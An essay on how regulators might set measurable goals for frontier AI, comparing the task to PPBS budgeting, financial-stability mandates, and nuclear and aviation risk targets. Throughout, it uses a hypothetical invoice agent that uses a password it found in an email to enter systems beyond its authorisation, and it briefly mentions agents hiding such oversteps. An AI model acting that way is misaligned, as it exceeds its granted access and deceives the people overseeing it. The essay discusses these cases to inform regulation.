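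Stanovsky and colleagues are right that no benchmark can guarantee an AI model's behaviour on every request, but they go too far in saying that we cannot be certain about it "to any extent". Statistics and monitoring can support a target for frequent, visible failures in familiar conditions. They are much less useful for setting targets for the events that frontier AI laws describe, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. There is no record of such events to sample from, an attacker can choose the inputs, and monitoring would find the failure too late. For these events, a regulator does need some account of how the harm would happen.

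### Why objectives are hard to fix early

A regulator who knows a lot about today's models still has to decide when to commit to a goal. In standard risk management, an organisation sets its objectives early, before it analyses its risks. Ziosi and colleagues give several reasons why this order works badly for frontier AI.

Safety goals normally start from a product's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model might chase unpaid invoices, write software and answer medical questions. Other companies then modify it and build it into their own products, which makes it unclear which company is responsible for what. The model's capabilities also change after the goal is written, so the goal can go out of date.

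The hardest problem is circular. To decide which oversteps to limit, a regulator needs to know which ones lead to serious harm, but she learns that from the risk analysis that the objective is supposed to guide. Existing frameworks, including one from the US standards agency NIST, recommend continual revision. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that it remains unclear when anyone knows enough to set the objectives at all. They see value in settling some first principles early, to avoid improvising a response to each surprise. A regulator could adopt a principle such as "Agents need permission to enter other people's systems" even while X stays blank.

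### Disagreement about the goal

American presidents have set quite different aims for AI policy. Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 called for "robust, reliable, repeatable and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 and issued an order calling for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Stanovsky and colleagues note that neither order specified how to measure its aims. Better measurement would have helped officials carry out either order, but not decide which one to prefer.

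The same dispute arises inside companies, because developers write detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Ziosi and colleagues report concerns that these specifications reflect the narrow range of people who work at AI companies, or the companies' interest in profit. Some researchers have proposed technical methods for balancing competing views within a model. Others call this approach "pluralism washing" because it does not change the underlying differences in power.

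The remedy for disagreement is a decision that the losing side can accept as legitimate. A legislature can vote, or a regulator can consult a panel that includes affected members of the public. Either gives developers a goal to work to, although the disagreement will remain and a later government may reverse the decision.

### The regulatory alignment problem

AI researchers use "the alignment problem" to mean the worry that an AI system may pursue goals that differ from human ones. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to regulation. It argues that regulation can go wrong through mismatch, where a rule does not reduce the harm it targets, and through value conflict, where one aim of regulation works against another.

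Guha and colleagues' main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They concluded that restricting chatbots might achieve little, and that inspecting laboratories that don't belong to the DNA-synthesis industry's safety consortium might do more. Their comparison used the chatbots of 2023, so it is weak evidence about a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged able to help well-resourced attackers significantly. But it is still worth asking whether the AI model is the best place to intervene.

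A rule can also require the right technique and still achieve nothing. Differential privacy, for example, protects people's data by adding statistical noise, and the strength of the protection depends on numerical settings. If a law required differential privacy without specifying those settings, a company could choose values too weak to protect anyone.

Mismatch often comes from a lack of knowledge, and better evidence can correct it. But value conflict can persist even when everyone has the facts and agrees on which values matter. US federal agencies, for example, had orders to check whether their programmes treated racial groups unequally, while privacy law required them to collect as little personal data as possible. Of 25 agencies, 21 reported that data problems hindered the checks.

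Sometimes the conflict is mathematical. Guha and colleagues cite a proof that certain definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. If two groups of borrowers default at different rates, an imperfect risk score cannot both indicate the same chance of default in each group and have the same false positive and false negative rates in each. If a regulator demands a "fair" score without choosing a definition, no company can build one that meets all of these definitions.

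When aims conflict, a regulator has to say which one to compromise, and by how much. For the agent, she might require complete logs but let people read them only when they suspect it has overstepped. That would sacrifice some privacy and make problems somewhat slower to find. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warns that putting even a term like "dangerous capabilities" into practice involves value judgments, so the regulator cannot avoid the choice by leaving the details to technical staff.

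### When vagueness is convenient

Guha and colleagues observe that a proposal exposes more conflicts as it becomes more concrete. This gives legislators a motive to stay vague, since those who would never agree on a number may all vote for "reasonable". The White House Accord's promise about "unintended" access may be an example, since six competing companies could sign it without learning what it would commit them to. But the wording does not prove a motive, because people who did not know what to require might have written the same thing.

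Companies also have an interest in how precise the rules are. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Wachter, who found that industry lobbying produced broad exemptions from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. But Guha and colleagues warn that large developers may support strict licensing because few of their competitors could meet the standard.

Levy and Perl's scheme suggests a possible remedy. A tester cannot issue a certificate until the authority has published an acceptable failure rate with its reasons, and the developer is not allowed to supply the rate. If a law also required the certificate for release, a missing rate would delay products, and companies that had accepted vague goals would start asking for a number. The authority might then choose one in a hurry, or its indecision might block useful systems. A legislature could reduce the second risk by setting a deadline,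 after which a cautious default applies.

### Is the goal already clear enough?

A simpler view is that governments know they want frontier developers to prevent mass-casualty events and loss of human control over AI, and lack only a way to measure how close a model comes to either. This view has some support in the three state laws, which share one definition of catastrophic risk, and in the EU's Code of Practice, which covers similar dangers. A regulator can act against these dangers without first deciding what makes a credit score fair.

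A regulator whose goal is "no mass-casualty events" cannot require a probability of zero unless it is willing to ban any model that might contribute to such an event. Suppose one official would accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and another only 1 in 1,000,000. If a perfect instrument measures a new model's yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, the first official approves the model and the second rejects it, although they share the goal and trust the measurement. Levy and Perl think AI regulation lacks a measuring instrument, but their own method cannot be applied until someone has chosen the acceptable rate.

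The meaning of "loss of control" is even less settled. California's reporting rule counts it only when someone dies or is injured, so a regulator who also wanted to stop agents from hiding that they had overstepped their limits would need a different definition before a better test.

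## What happened when governments tried to set goals for whole institutions?

One of the most ambitious government attempts to make institutions define precisely what they are for was the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which President Lyndon Johnson extended across the US federal government in 1965. In his *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, Johnson (1965) promised that the system would let the government "identify our national goals with precision", choose the most urgent ones and find the cheapest way to reach them.

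The idea came from the Defense Department, which had used a similar system since 1961 to compare ways of carrying out the same military mission. Johnson wanted the method to work for schools, parks and poverty programmes as well.

### What agencies had to write down

Seven weeks later the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, sent out instructions that 22 agencies had to follow and 17 smaller ones were encouraged to follow. Schultze's *Letter to Honorable W. F. Raborn, Jr. from Charles L. Schultze* (1965), the copy sent to the head of the CIA, shows how the Bureau expected the system to work.

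Each agency had to sort everything it did by purpose, even where that cut across its departments. One category might be improving higher education. Each category was divided into narrower objectives, such as better language training, and each objective into the specific goods and services the agency would provide. The Bureau's example at the lowest level was the number of teachers to train in the "new mathematics".

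The agency then wrote a plan, usually for five years, with numerical objectives wherever possible. The Bureau suggested counting the hours of Spanish-language broadcasts by the Voice of America, the young people trained in Job Corps camps and the patients in federally supported mental hospitals. The agency also had to write a memorandum on each category every year. It compared the costs and effects of alternative programmes and even alternative objectives, and showed how far the agency's recommendations depended on uncertain assumptions.

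Most of these numbers measure activity. A count of broadcast hours does not show whether anyone listened. The number of patients in a mental hospital could rise because the hospital was reaching more people who needed help, or because it was failing to get patients well enough to leave. An agency could therefore fill in every number and leave its purpose as vague as before. The Bureau accepted that some programmes might have no adequate physical measure, and asked agencies to be as concrete as they could.

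### What the agencies produced

Agencies had little time to set up the system. According to *Performance Budgeting* (GAO, 1997), a history by Congress's audit office, they had ten days to name a responsible official, another twenty to draft their categories, and until 1 February 1966 to finish them. The Defense Department's version had taken several hundred analysts and more than ten years to develop. *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966) reports that agencies first used the system in May 1966, for spending that would begin fourteen months later.

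By November 1966 Johnson was complaining that too many agencies had been slow to set up PPBS. The government created almost 900 posts for it in the first two years, and more than 4,500 staff had attended training within four years. But many of the annual memoranda contained no analysis of major alternatives, though this was their main purpose. The Bureau responded by asking for memoranda on far fewer issues.

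The new documents also had little connection to the real budget. Congress still voted money under the old headings, so agencies kept two sets of categories and, from 1967, had to produce a "crosswalk" to translate between them. Some members of Congress objected that they could not see the PPBS documents. The government formally dropped the system in 1971 "with remarkably little comment", in GAO's words.

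### Was it the rush or the task?

President Nixon's next attempt, Management by Objectives, suggests that haste, which some people involved blamed at the time, was only part of the trouble. From 1973 he asked 21 agencies to propose their own 10 or 15 most important objectives, with as little paperwork as possible. The proposals included "the abolition of crime in society" and making the US merchant fleet "the most competitive in the world". GAO notes that agencies also proposed objectives that nobody could achieve within a year, such as finding a cure for cancer, and others beyond their managers' control, such as improving water quality.

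The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought the task was impossible. In *PPBS*, Wildavsky (1967) separated two meanings of efficiency. In the first, a technician receives a fixed objective and looks for the cheapest way to meet it. In the second, the analyst changes the objective to suit the money, because people often cannot tell whether an objective is worth having until they know its price. A health department may want to eliminate a disease until it learns what preventing the last hundred cases would cost. PPBS asked agencies to state objectives that they could only work out by making spending choices.

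In a 1969 essay, *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS*, Wildavsky argued that agencies could not do programme budgeting because nobody knew how. It required them to connect all their activities to all their purposes and compare the results, and it gave senior officials large amounts of data they could not use. He thought the Defense Department was a special case because it could draw on a small group of analysts who had already studied military problems for years.

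Wildavsky had also noticed in his earlier work on budgets that politicians settle disputes more easily when they argue about dollars rather than basic policy. Two senators who disagree about what a college is for can still compromise on the size of its grant. PPBS made such compromises harder by putting the disagreement about purpose in writing. Agencies similarly warned that no analysis could settle the choice between health and education. The U.S. Senate's *Planning-Programming-Budgeting* observes that in foreign affairs, unmeasurable factors often outweigh measurable ones.

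PPBS was not a total failure. In *Looking back at PPBS*, Havens (1977), a GAO official who had spent ten years in the budget office, complained that critics blamed such techniques for not doing things that intelligent people should never have expected of them. GAO credits PPBS with lasting increases in the amount and quality of programme evaluation, and the Defense Department was still using its version in 1997. Wildavsky himself wanted to keep the analysis but apply it to a few well-chosen problems, instead of requiring everyone to do it for everything.

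### A duty to keep the financial system stable

Central banks offer a more recent comparison, and a useful one because many of them have one goal with a number and another without.

Low inflation is the goal with a number. The British government, for example, gives the Bank of England a target of 2% a year, and the Bank's governor must explain in a public letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. According to the Bank of England's *The BoE statutory monetary policy objectives*, the Bank can use its judgement to make trade-offs about how fast inflation should return to 2%. But anyone who reads the monthly figures can tell whether the Bank has missed the target.

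Financial stability is the goal without a number. Khan found that many countries changed their central bank laws after the 2008 crisis, including the objectives in them (*Central Bank Legal Frameworks in the Aftermath of the Global Financial Crisis*, 2017). Central banks often became responsible for "macroprudential" policy, which tries to protect the financial system as a whole as well as each bank in it. A decade after the crisis, Demekas still saw fundamental questions about what stability meant and how to achieve it (*Building an effective financial stability policy framework*).

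The economist Ricardo Reis had suggested conditions for giving a central bank this extra goal, the first of which was a measurable definition (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2013). Archer (2016), an official at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, argued in a personal view, *A coming crisis of legitimacy*, that central banks had no such definition. They could describe the goal only as the absence of crises or, worse, the absence of "too much" instability. They could not say how much stability was worth the sacrifices needed to achieve it, or reliably tell a harmful change in financial conditions from a healthy one.

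Archer points out that no central bank law defines "price stability" either, so vague legislation does not explain why financial stability is harder to define. Central banks and governments later set a numerical inflation target in documents outside the law, which they could do because such a target needs only one main quantity. A full definition of financial stability would have to cover, among other things, the resilience of the system, the protection of inexperienced savers and the cost to taxpayers, while keeping professional investors worried enough about losses to be careful. These aims conflict, because a government that rescues every investor encourages them all to take more risk.

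### What the stability authorities did instead

One substitute for a target was a set of warning signs. The best known is the credit-to-GDP gap. Analysts divide a country's total lending to households and businesses by its annual output, then subtract the long-run trend of that ratio. A large positive gap means borrowing has grown unusually fast, which has often happened before banking crises.

The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, linked the gap to a countercyclical buffer of extra capital that banks should hold in good times. Under its guide, the buffer is zero while the gap *g* is below 2 percentage points and reaches 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Between 2 and 10 points, the buffer is 2.5% × (*g* − 2)/8, so a gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25%.

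The committee told national authorities to treat this formula as a starting point rather than a rule. In June 2017 the formula pointed to no buffer for Britain because the gap was well below zero, but the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the buffer to 0.5% after looking at a wider range of evidence and judging overall risk to be normal. Edge and Liang (2017) note that decisions like this may need the economic analysis of central banks, the expertise of bank supervisors and the political judgement of governments, and many countries set up committees to bring these together.

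In 2009 US officials used stress tests to set each bank a requirement that an inspector could check, even though nobody had defined financial stability. They described a severe recession and estimated its effect on the 19 largest American bank holding companies. Each had to finish the imagined recession with enough capital, including common equity worth at least 4% of its risk-weighted assets. Ten fell short, and officials told them to raise a total of about $75 billion.

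Officials rarely agree on whether a boom in asset prices is a bubble, so Brookings' *Central banks need a bigger and bolder mandate* likewise recommends that they instead use stress tests to ask whether a change in financing conditions could disrupt the economy.

Regulators still have to judge which scenario a stress test should use. The American "adverse" scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, but it actually averaged 9.3%. A European test in July 2010 did much worse. It had a clear pass mark but left out much of the danger banks faced. Only 7 of 91 banks failed, and both of Ireland's largest passed, but about four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

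Another problem with a vague goal is that nobody can tell when an authority has gone beyond it. The BIS warns of "mission creep", in which officials use stability powers to manage the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. Archer worried that central banks would lose public trust if they put existing powers to new uses without the legislature's approval. But he didn't think they could wait for a perfect definition, because another crisis might come first.

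### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on its aim

Six years before PPBS, the economist Charles Lindblom explained why a system like it would struggle. *The Science of Muddling Through* (1959) describes two ways to make policy. An official using the "root" method ranks all the relevant values, lists every possible policy and picks the one that serves those values best. An official using the "branch" method compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one and discovers what she values by choosing among them.

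Lindblom argued that nobody can follow the root method on a complex problem, and that the branch method lets people agree on a policy without agreeing on what it is for. His example was the extension of old-age insurance in the United States. Liberals wanted a stronger federal welfare system, while conservatives wanted to weaken unions' demands for private pensions, and both could vote for the same bill. Under PPBS, an agency would have had to choose an objective to file the programme under.

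The same could happen with AI agents. A bank that fears fraud might want a rule that agents get a person's approval before every payment. A trade union might want the rule because it keeps a person in the job, and an insurer might want it because it makes clear who is to blame. A regulator could probably get all three to support the rule, but would lose some of them if she first asked everyone to sign a statement of its purpose.

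However, agreement is weak evidence that a rule works, and the people a rule harms may have had no say in it. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror also argued in 1964 that small steps are a good method only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the available remedies are changing much. Old-age insurance meets those conditions fairly well, but AI agents have changed a great deal in two years.

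### When defining the problem is the hard part

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, called most public policy problems "wicked". A wicked problem has no agreed formulation and no point at which the work is finished. A chess puzzle is "tame" because the player knows what would count as a solution and can tell when she has found it. Planners also can't practise on a wicked problem. By the time a motorway turns out to be a mistake, it has already displaced the people who lived there.

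Their clearest example was poverty. If poverty is a lack of income, its cause might be a weak economy or a lack of skills. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem may lie in the schools, and so on. Each definition points to a different remedy, so choosing a definition largely determines the policy.

Oversteps by AI agents are partly like this. Suppose the invoice agent uses the password it found. One official blames careless training and wants rules for developers. Another blames the employer who gave the agent access to the whole mailbox and wants rules for customers. A third asks why the password was in an email at all. Each would count different events as failures.

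Calling a problem wicked can also become an excuse for not trying to solve it. Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe argued in 2019 that the distinction between wicked and tame problems is unsound and that problems differ by degree. A regulator can make a problem tamer by asking for less. Making AI agents safe is about as wicked a problem as poverty, but a rule that agents must not use passwords nobody gave them is specific enough to test.

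### Which work can an official see?

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) gives a more practical way to predict where targets will work. He sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do and whether they can observe the results. The last column of this table extends his scheme to AI.

| Wilson's type | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | His examples | A counterpart in AI oversight |
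|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Tax collection | Counting an agent's oversteps in repeatable trial tasks |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime | Checking that a developer ran its promised tests for a disaster that has never happened |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war | Investigating an incident where the damage is plain but the developer's earlier decisions are not |
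| Coping | No | No | Diplomats, teachers | Judging whether a company's culture prevents disasters |

Numerical targets suit production agencies best. In a procedural agency, managers can't see whether the work achieves its purpose, so they tend to supervise how staff do it. A peacetime army drills, inspects and keeps records because nobody can measure how well it would fight. The American AI laws similarly emphasize documents and compliance with a developer's own procedures, and Wilson's scheme suggests that even a legislature under no pressure from industry would be tempted to do the same. The scheme also helps explain why PPBS suited diplomacy so badly.

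An agency's type can change, as the two armies show. Officials can sometimes create a result to observe when none occurs naturally. A stress test does this by simulating a recession's effect on a bank, although the result is only as good as the scenario its designers imagined.

### Do vague goals make agencies perform worse?

Until the 2000s, scholars mostly argued about vague goals without measuring them. In 2005, Young Han Chun and Hal Rainey published two studies that measured how vague the goals of 115 US federal agencies were. They drew much of their data from the plans that agencies had to publish under a 1993 law, a successor to PPBS.

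They measured several kinds of ambiguity:

- how much rule-writing an agency did relative to the laws it administered, as a sign of how much those laws left open
- what share of its performance indicators were subjective or merely counted workload
- how many long-term goals and annual targets it had, on the reasoning that an agency with dozens of priorities has not really set any

They then compared these measures with a large survey of federal employees. Employees in agencies with more ambiguous goals tended to give lower ratings to productivity, work quality, customer service and management.

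Later studies had similar findings. In a 2006 paper on managers in state health and human services agencies, Sanjay Pandey and Bradley Wright found that those who thought their agency's goals were vague were also less sure what their own jobs required. Chan Su Jung reported in 2014 that federal programmes with vaguer goals got lower scores from the White House budget office, partly because the office's scoring system penalised programmes that lacked clear measures.

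None of these studies shows that making a goal more precise would improve an agency. The difficulty of a job such as diplomacy may explain both an agency's vague goals and its disappointing results. Employees' ratings are also only a proxy for performance. And counting targets doesn't show whether they are the right ones, so an agency that pursued a precise but harmful goal would score well for clarity. The research does make it harder to argue that vagueness is harmless, at least for the people who work under it.

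### Limits for companies are an easier task

Johnson asked his Cabinet to adopt PPBS, which required officials to say what the best use of public money would be, and so to weigh schools against hospitals. A regulator of AI agents only has to say what companies must prevent. People who could never agree on what an ideal agent would do may still agree that it should not enter a stranger's computer system.

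But central banks also had a negative goal, "no crises", and it was only partly useful. They still had to decide how much risk was too much, just as a goal of "no unauthorised actions" leaves open how many such actions are tolerable in exchange for useful agents.

Bank supervisors made more progress once they turned a duty about the whole system into a requirement for each bank. A regulator could do the same for AI agents by writing a small set of bad situations, such as an exposed password, an urgent deadline and an employer who cannot be reached, and requiring every agent to stay within its authorisation in all of them. This would not require a general theory of safe agents. The regulator would have less evidence to work from than bank supervisors, who can add up a bank's loans and look at past recessions. The Irish case shows that even bank supervisors can leave out the situation that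 matters.

Limits on individual companies can also miss risks that companies create together. Archer notes that before 2008, supervisors watched over individual institutions and central banks kept prices stable, but this did not make the financial system safe. An AI agent that oversteps in 1 of every 1,000 tasks may look acceptable in a trial, but if customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it will overstep 10,000 times a day. If thousands of companies use the same model, they may also share its flaws, so one misleading email could set off the same overstep in all of them at once. A pass mark of "no more than X tasks in Y" would therefore need to account for how widely companies will use the agent, which a developer may not know when it runs the test.

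## How did nuclear and aviation regulators put numbers on "safe enough"?

American nuclear regulators began with a duty as vague as any in today's AI laws. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" but left the meaning of that phrase to the technical judgement of the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over that duty in the 1970s and did not settle on numbers for acceptable risk until 1986, thirty-two years after the Act.

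### Licensing reactors without a number

At first nobody could estimate how likely a serious nuclear accident was. Engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each one, and designed plants to contain them. They also relied on "defence in depth", several layers of protection, so that the public would stay safe if one failed. Regulators who licensed plants this way accepted some remaining risk without calculating it, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

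Several people proposed limits anyway. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested judging reactors by how often an accident might happen and how much radioactive iodine it would release. In 1973 American regulatory staff suggested that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). But regulators had no established way to check whether a plant met such a figure.

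The Reactor Safety Study, a US government project published in 1975, estimated the chance of reactor accidents using a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with how often something goes wrong, then multiply by the chance of each further failure needed to cause an accident. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity once every 10 years, its emergency generators all fail on 1 in 1,000 of those occasions, and staff then fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 10. The reactor core would overheat by this route about once in 100,000 years. The analysts do the same for every other route they can identify and add up the results.

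In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Two months later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert group that advises the NRC, recommended numerical safety goals. The committee conceded that decisions would often rest mainly on engineering judgement, but thought that numbers would give people a yardstick for that judgement. A presidential commission and the NRC's own inquiry also told the agency to explain its aims better.

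### A first proposal with two numbers for each risk

The committee published a trial set of goals in October 1980. Each risk had an upper limit, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower goal to aim for. For example, the upper limit for cancer deaths was 10 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated, slightly more than a large reactor produces in a year, and the goal was fewer than 2. The committee based the upper limit on its estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill between 10 and 200 people for the same amount of electricity.

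The committee also gave some deaths more weight than others. Its limits on early deaths were five times stricter than those on deaths from cancer many years later. It counted deaths in a single large accident more heavily than the same number spread over many accidents. Even a plant that met the limits would have to make any further improvement that cost less than $1 million per cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death avoided.

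These were value judgements, and other people chose quite different numbers. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, proposed that the most exposed neighbour of a plant should face a yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000. Chauncey Starr, of the electricity industry's research institute, wanted an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000, which he considered comparable to the risks people accept in everyday life. He paired this limit with a much lower target for designers.

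### Six years of revision

The NRC held two workshops in 1981, published draft safety goals in 1982, and adopted a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. During the trial, staff could not use the goals to license plants and nobody could argue about them in the agency's hearings, so a badly chosen number could do little damage. Staff also compared the goals with a few past decisions. The goals would generally have led to the same results, but this depended on how staff applied them and dealt with uncertainty.

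The Commission issued its final policy statement in August 1986, almost six years after the committee's proposal. The statement set two qualitative goals. Individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from nuclear plants. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

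Two numerical objectives supported these goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The 1983 trial version had measured the average cancer risk within 50 miles of a plant. Shortening the distance made the objective somewhat stricter, because people far from a plant face less risk and bring down the average. The Commission also dropped the trial version's limit on how often a core may melt and its guideline for how much to spend on reducing radiation doses.

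The Commission chose 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation. It thought the figure was low enough for people near a plant to have "no special concern" about living there, and added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. A regulator could defend 0.05% or 0.5% in much the same way, but she has to pick one figure before she can use it to judge a rule.

### From death rates to a yearly limit

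The objectives are percentages of other risks, so multiplying them by death rates gives the limits. Accidents of all kinds killed roughly 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year, and cancer killed about 2 in every 1,000.

Prompt death: 5/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 5 in 10 million, or 1 in 2 million a year.

Fatal cancer: 2/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 2 in 1 million, or 1 in 500,000 a year.

Suppose 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant that exactly meets the first limit. On average, reactor accidents there would cause one prompt death among them every thousand years. That is too rare for an inspector to confirm by counting deaths, so she would need a model of everything between a broken pump and a death nearby, including the weather that day and how quickly people evacuate.

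### From deaths to damaged cores

The NRC therefore needed proxies that depended more on the plant and less on its surroundings. In 1987 the advisory committee proposed arranging the goals in levels, each simpler to check than the one above. Under its later guidelines, a lower level should be consistent with the one above it and not so strict that it became a new policy.

The NRC's first attempt failed because it was too strict. The 1986 statement had suggested, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". Staff spent several years trying to define it and concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. Arithmetic explains part of the gap. If large releases happen once in a million reactor-years, the yearly risk of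 prompt death for people living within a mile reaches 1 in 2 million only if each release kills half of them. The Commission stopped looking for a definition in 1993.

Two other proxies worked better. The first is core damage frequency, how often the reactor's fuel is likely to overheat and suffer severe damage, with a target of less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The second involves the containment, the strong sealed building around the reactor. If the containment fails in no more than 1 in 10 of these accidents, a large release should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years:

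1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000.

The second target later became the "large early release frequency", which covers releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate. NRC staff judged from existing risk assessments that this target should be about 1 in 100,000. Dividing the prompt-death limit by this figure gives 5%, so a plant that meets the release target also meets the health objective as long as an average person living within a mile would have less than a 5% chance of dying in such a release.

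| Level | What it limits | Number | What an analyst has to model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualitative goals | "Significant" added risk to individuals and society | None | Nothing until someone defines "significant" |
| Health objectives | Prompt deaths within 1 mile; fatal cancers within 10 miles | 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year | The plant, the containment, the weather, evacuation and the effects of radiation |
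| Large early release | Radioactive releases before people can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 reactor-years | The plant and the containment |
| Core damage | Severe damage to the fuel | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years | The plant alone |

The core damage target is stricter than the health objectives require. The advisory committee noted that the health objectives alone could allow core damage more often than once in 1,000 reactor-years, because the containment and evacuation would protect most people. It still wanted to keep the target at once in 10,000 reactor-years, partly because defence in depth means a plant should not rely entirely on its containment. The Commission had also recognised in 1986 that severe core damage can destroy public confidence in nuclear power even if nobody outside the plant is hurt. The Atomic Industrial Forum had reached the same figure by asking how often the country could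 tolerate another Three Mile Island. With 100 reactors, that rate means one such accident a century.

An AI regulator could use the same two-part structure for the invoice agent, with one target for how often the agent tries a password it was not given and another for how often the customer's security lets it in. The nuclear calculation multiplies the rate of core damage by the chance that the containment fails *given* that damage, because the accident may also weaken the containment. The same condition would matter for an agent, because one persistent enough to try a stolen password may also be better at getting past the next barrier.

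### What the goals did not settle

Travers (2001), then the NRC's senior manager, told the Commission in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy statement "was not a regulation". A plant operator still had to obey all the ordinary rules on design, construction, testing and maintenance, even if it met the goals. In 1990 the Commission considered its risk estimates too uncertain to use the numerical objectives as licensing requirements.

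Several operating plants did not meet the core damage target, according to a memo by the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, attached to *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998). She gave this as one argument against giving the target a higher status.

The goals mainly helped the NRC judge its own rules. To require more of existing plants than adequate protection, the agency normally has to show that the change will improve safety substantially and justify its cost. Staff use the core damage target to decide whether an improvement is substantial. Travers's proposed revision therefore described the goals as guidance on "how far to go" with safety improvements. The goals can give a regulator a reason to stop asking for improvements as well as a reason to ask for more.

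The NRC still has no general definition of adequate protection. Jamali (2015), a former adviser at the US Department of Energy, wrote that the Act, the NRC and the courts had never defined it concretely and had deliberately left the NRC to decide case by case. A plant that complies with the rules is presumed to provide adequate protection. If the NRC decides that a measure is necessary for adequate protection, it can order it without weighing the cost, so a fixed definition would reduce its power.

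The advisory committee found a way to infer a number from the agency's decisions. Every licensed plant provides adequate protection by definition, so the riskiest licensed plant shows how much risk the term allows. The committee thought this was probably more risk than the safety goals allow. It suggested in 1997 that the NRC might eventually replace "adequate protection" with a stated level of acceptable risk, which the public would find easier to understand. The NRC has not done so. The Commission rejected a revised policy statement in 2001, and the 1986 version still stands. According to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a proposal to make a comprehensive risk metric a requirement for new types of reactor was a departure from earlier practice.

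The goals also cover risk to society less fully than they seem to. The cancer objective supports the goal on risk to society, but it measures the average risk to a person and ignores how many people live nearby. A plant that just meets the objective would cause an average of one cancer death every 500 years if 1,000 people live within 10 miles, and two a year if a million do.

The 1980 proposal also set no limit on the loss of farmland and water supplies. It discussed these losses, but the committee lacked a sound reason for any particular figure. In 1986 the reactor accident at Chernobyl contaminated large areas of the Soviet Union, and NRC staff later cited it as evidence that lost land can be a major harm to society. In 2000 the staff still advised against a separate goal for land contamination, because their models could not predict it well enough at long distances. After the Fukushima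 accident in Japan in 2011, most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore larger changes in how it treated economic damage. The Commission chose to update its guidance on costs and benefits instead.

The Commission left sabotage out of its safety goals, saying it had no basis for measuring that risk. It promised to do everything necessary to keep the risk low by other means. The omission limits how much AI regulators can borrow from these goals, since their laws also cover deliberate misuse.

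### One in a billion flight-hours

Aviation regulators had a long record of crashes to work from, unlike nuclear regulators. The guidance accompanying the rules for large passenger aircraft explains how they derived the figure of one in a billion from that record.

Past experience suggested that causes connected with the aircraft or its operation led to about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Failures in the aircraft's systems, such as its controls or electrical supply, caused about 10% of these accidents. Regulators decided that new designs should be no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per 10 million flight-hours for all systems together.

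A limit for all the systems together was awkward to use, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until engineers had analysed every system. The regulators therefore assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause a catastrophe, and divided the total equally:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, and an aircraft may have many of them. The guidance calls its assumption of 100 such conditions arbitrary. An aircraft with 200 could meet the limit for every one and still miss the original target by a factor of two. But dividing the target meant that the team designing the rudder controls could work to its own number without waiting for the team designing the brakes.

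A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so manufacturers cannot show such a low rate by test flights alone. They combine failure rates for individual parts, much as nuclear analysts do. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 flight-hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The systems are not independent if a single fault can disable both, and the calculation can then be almost worthless. For this reason, the rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

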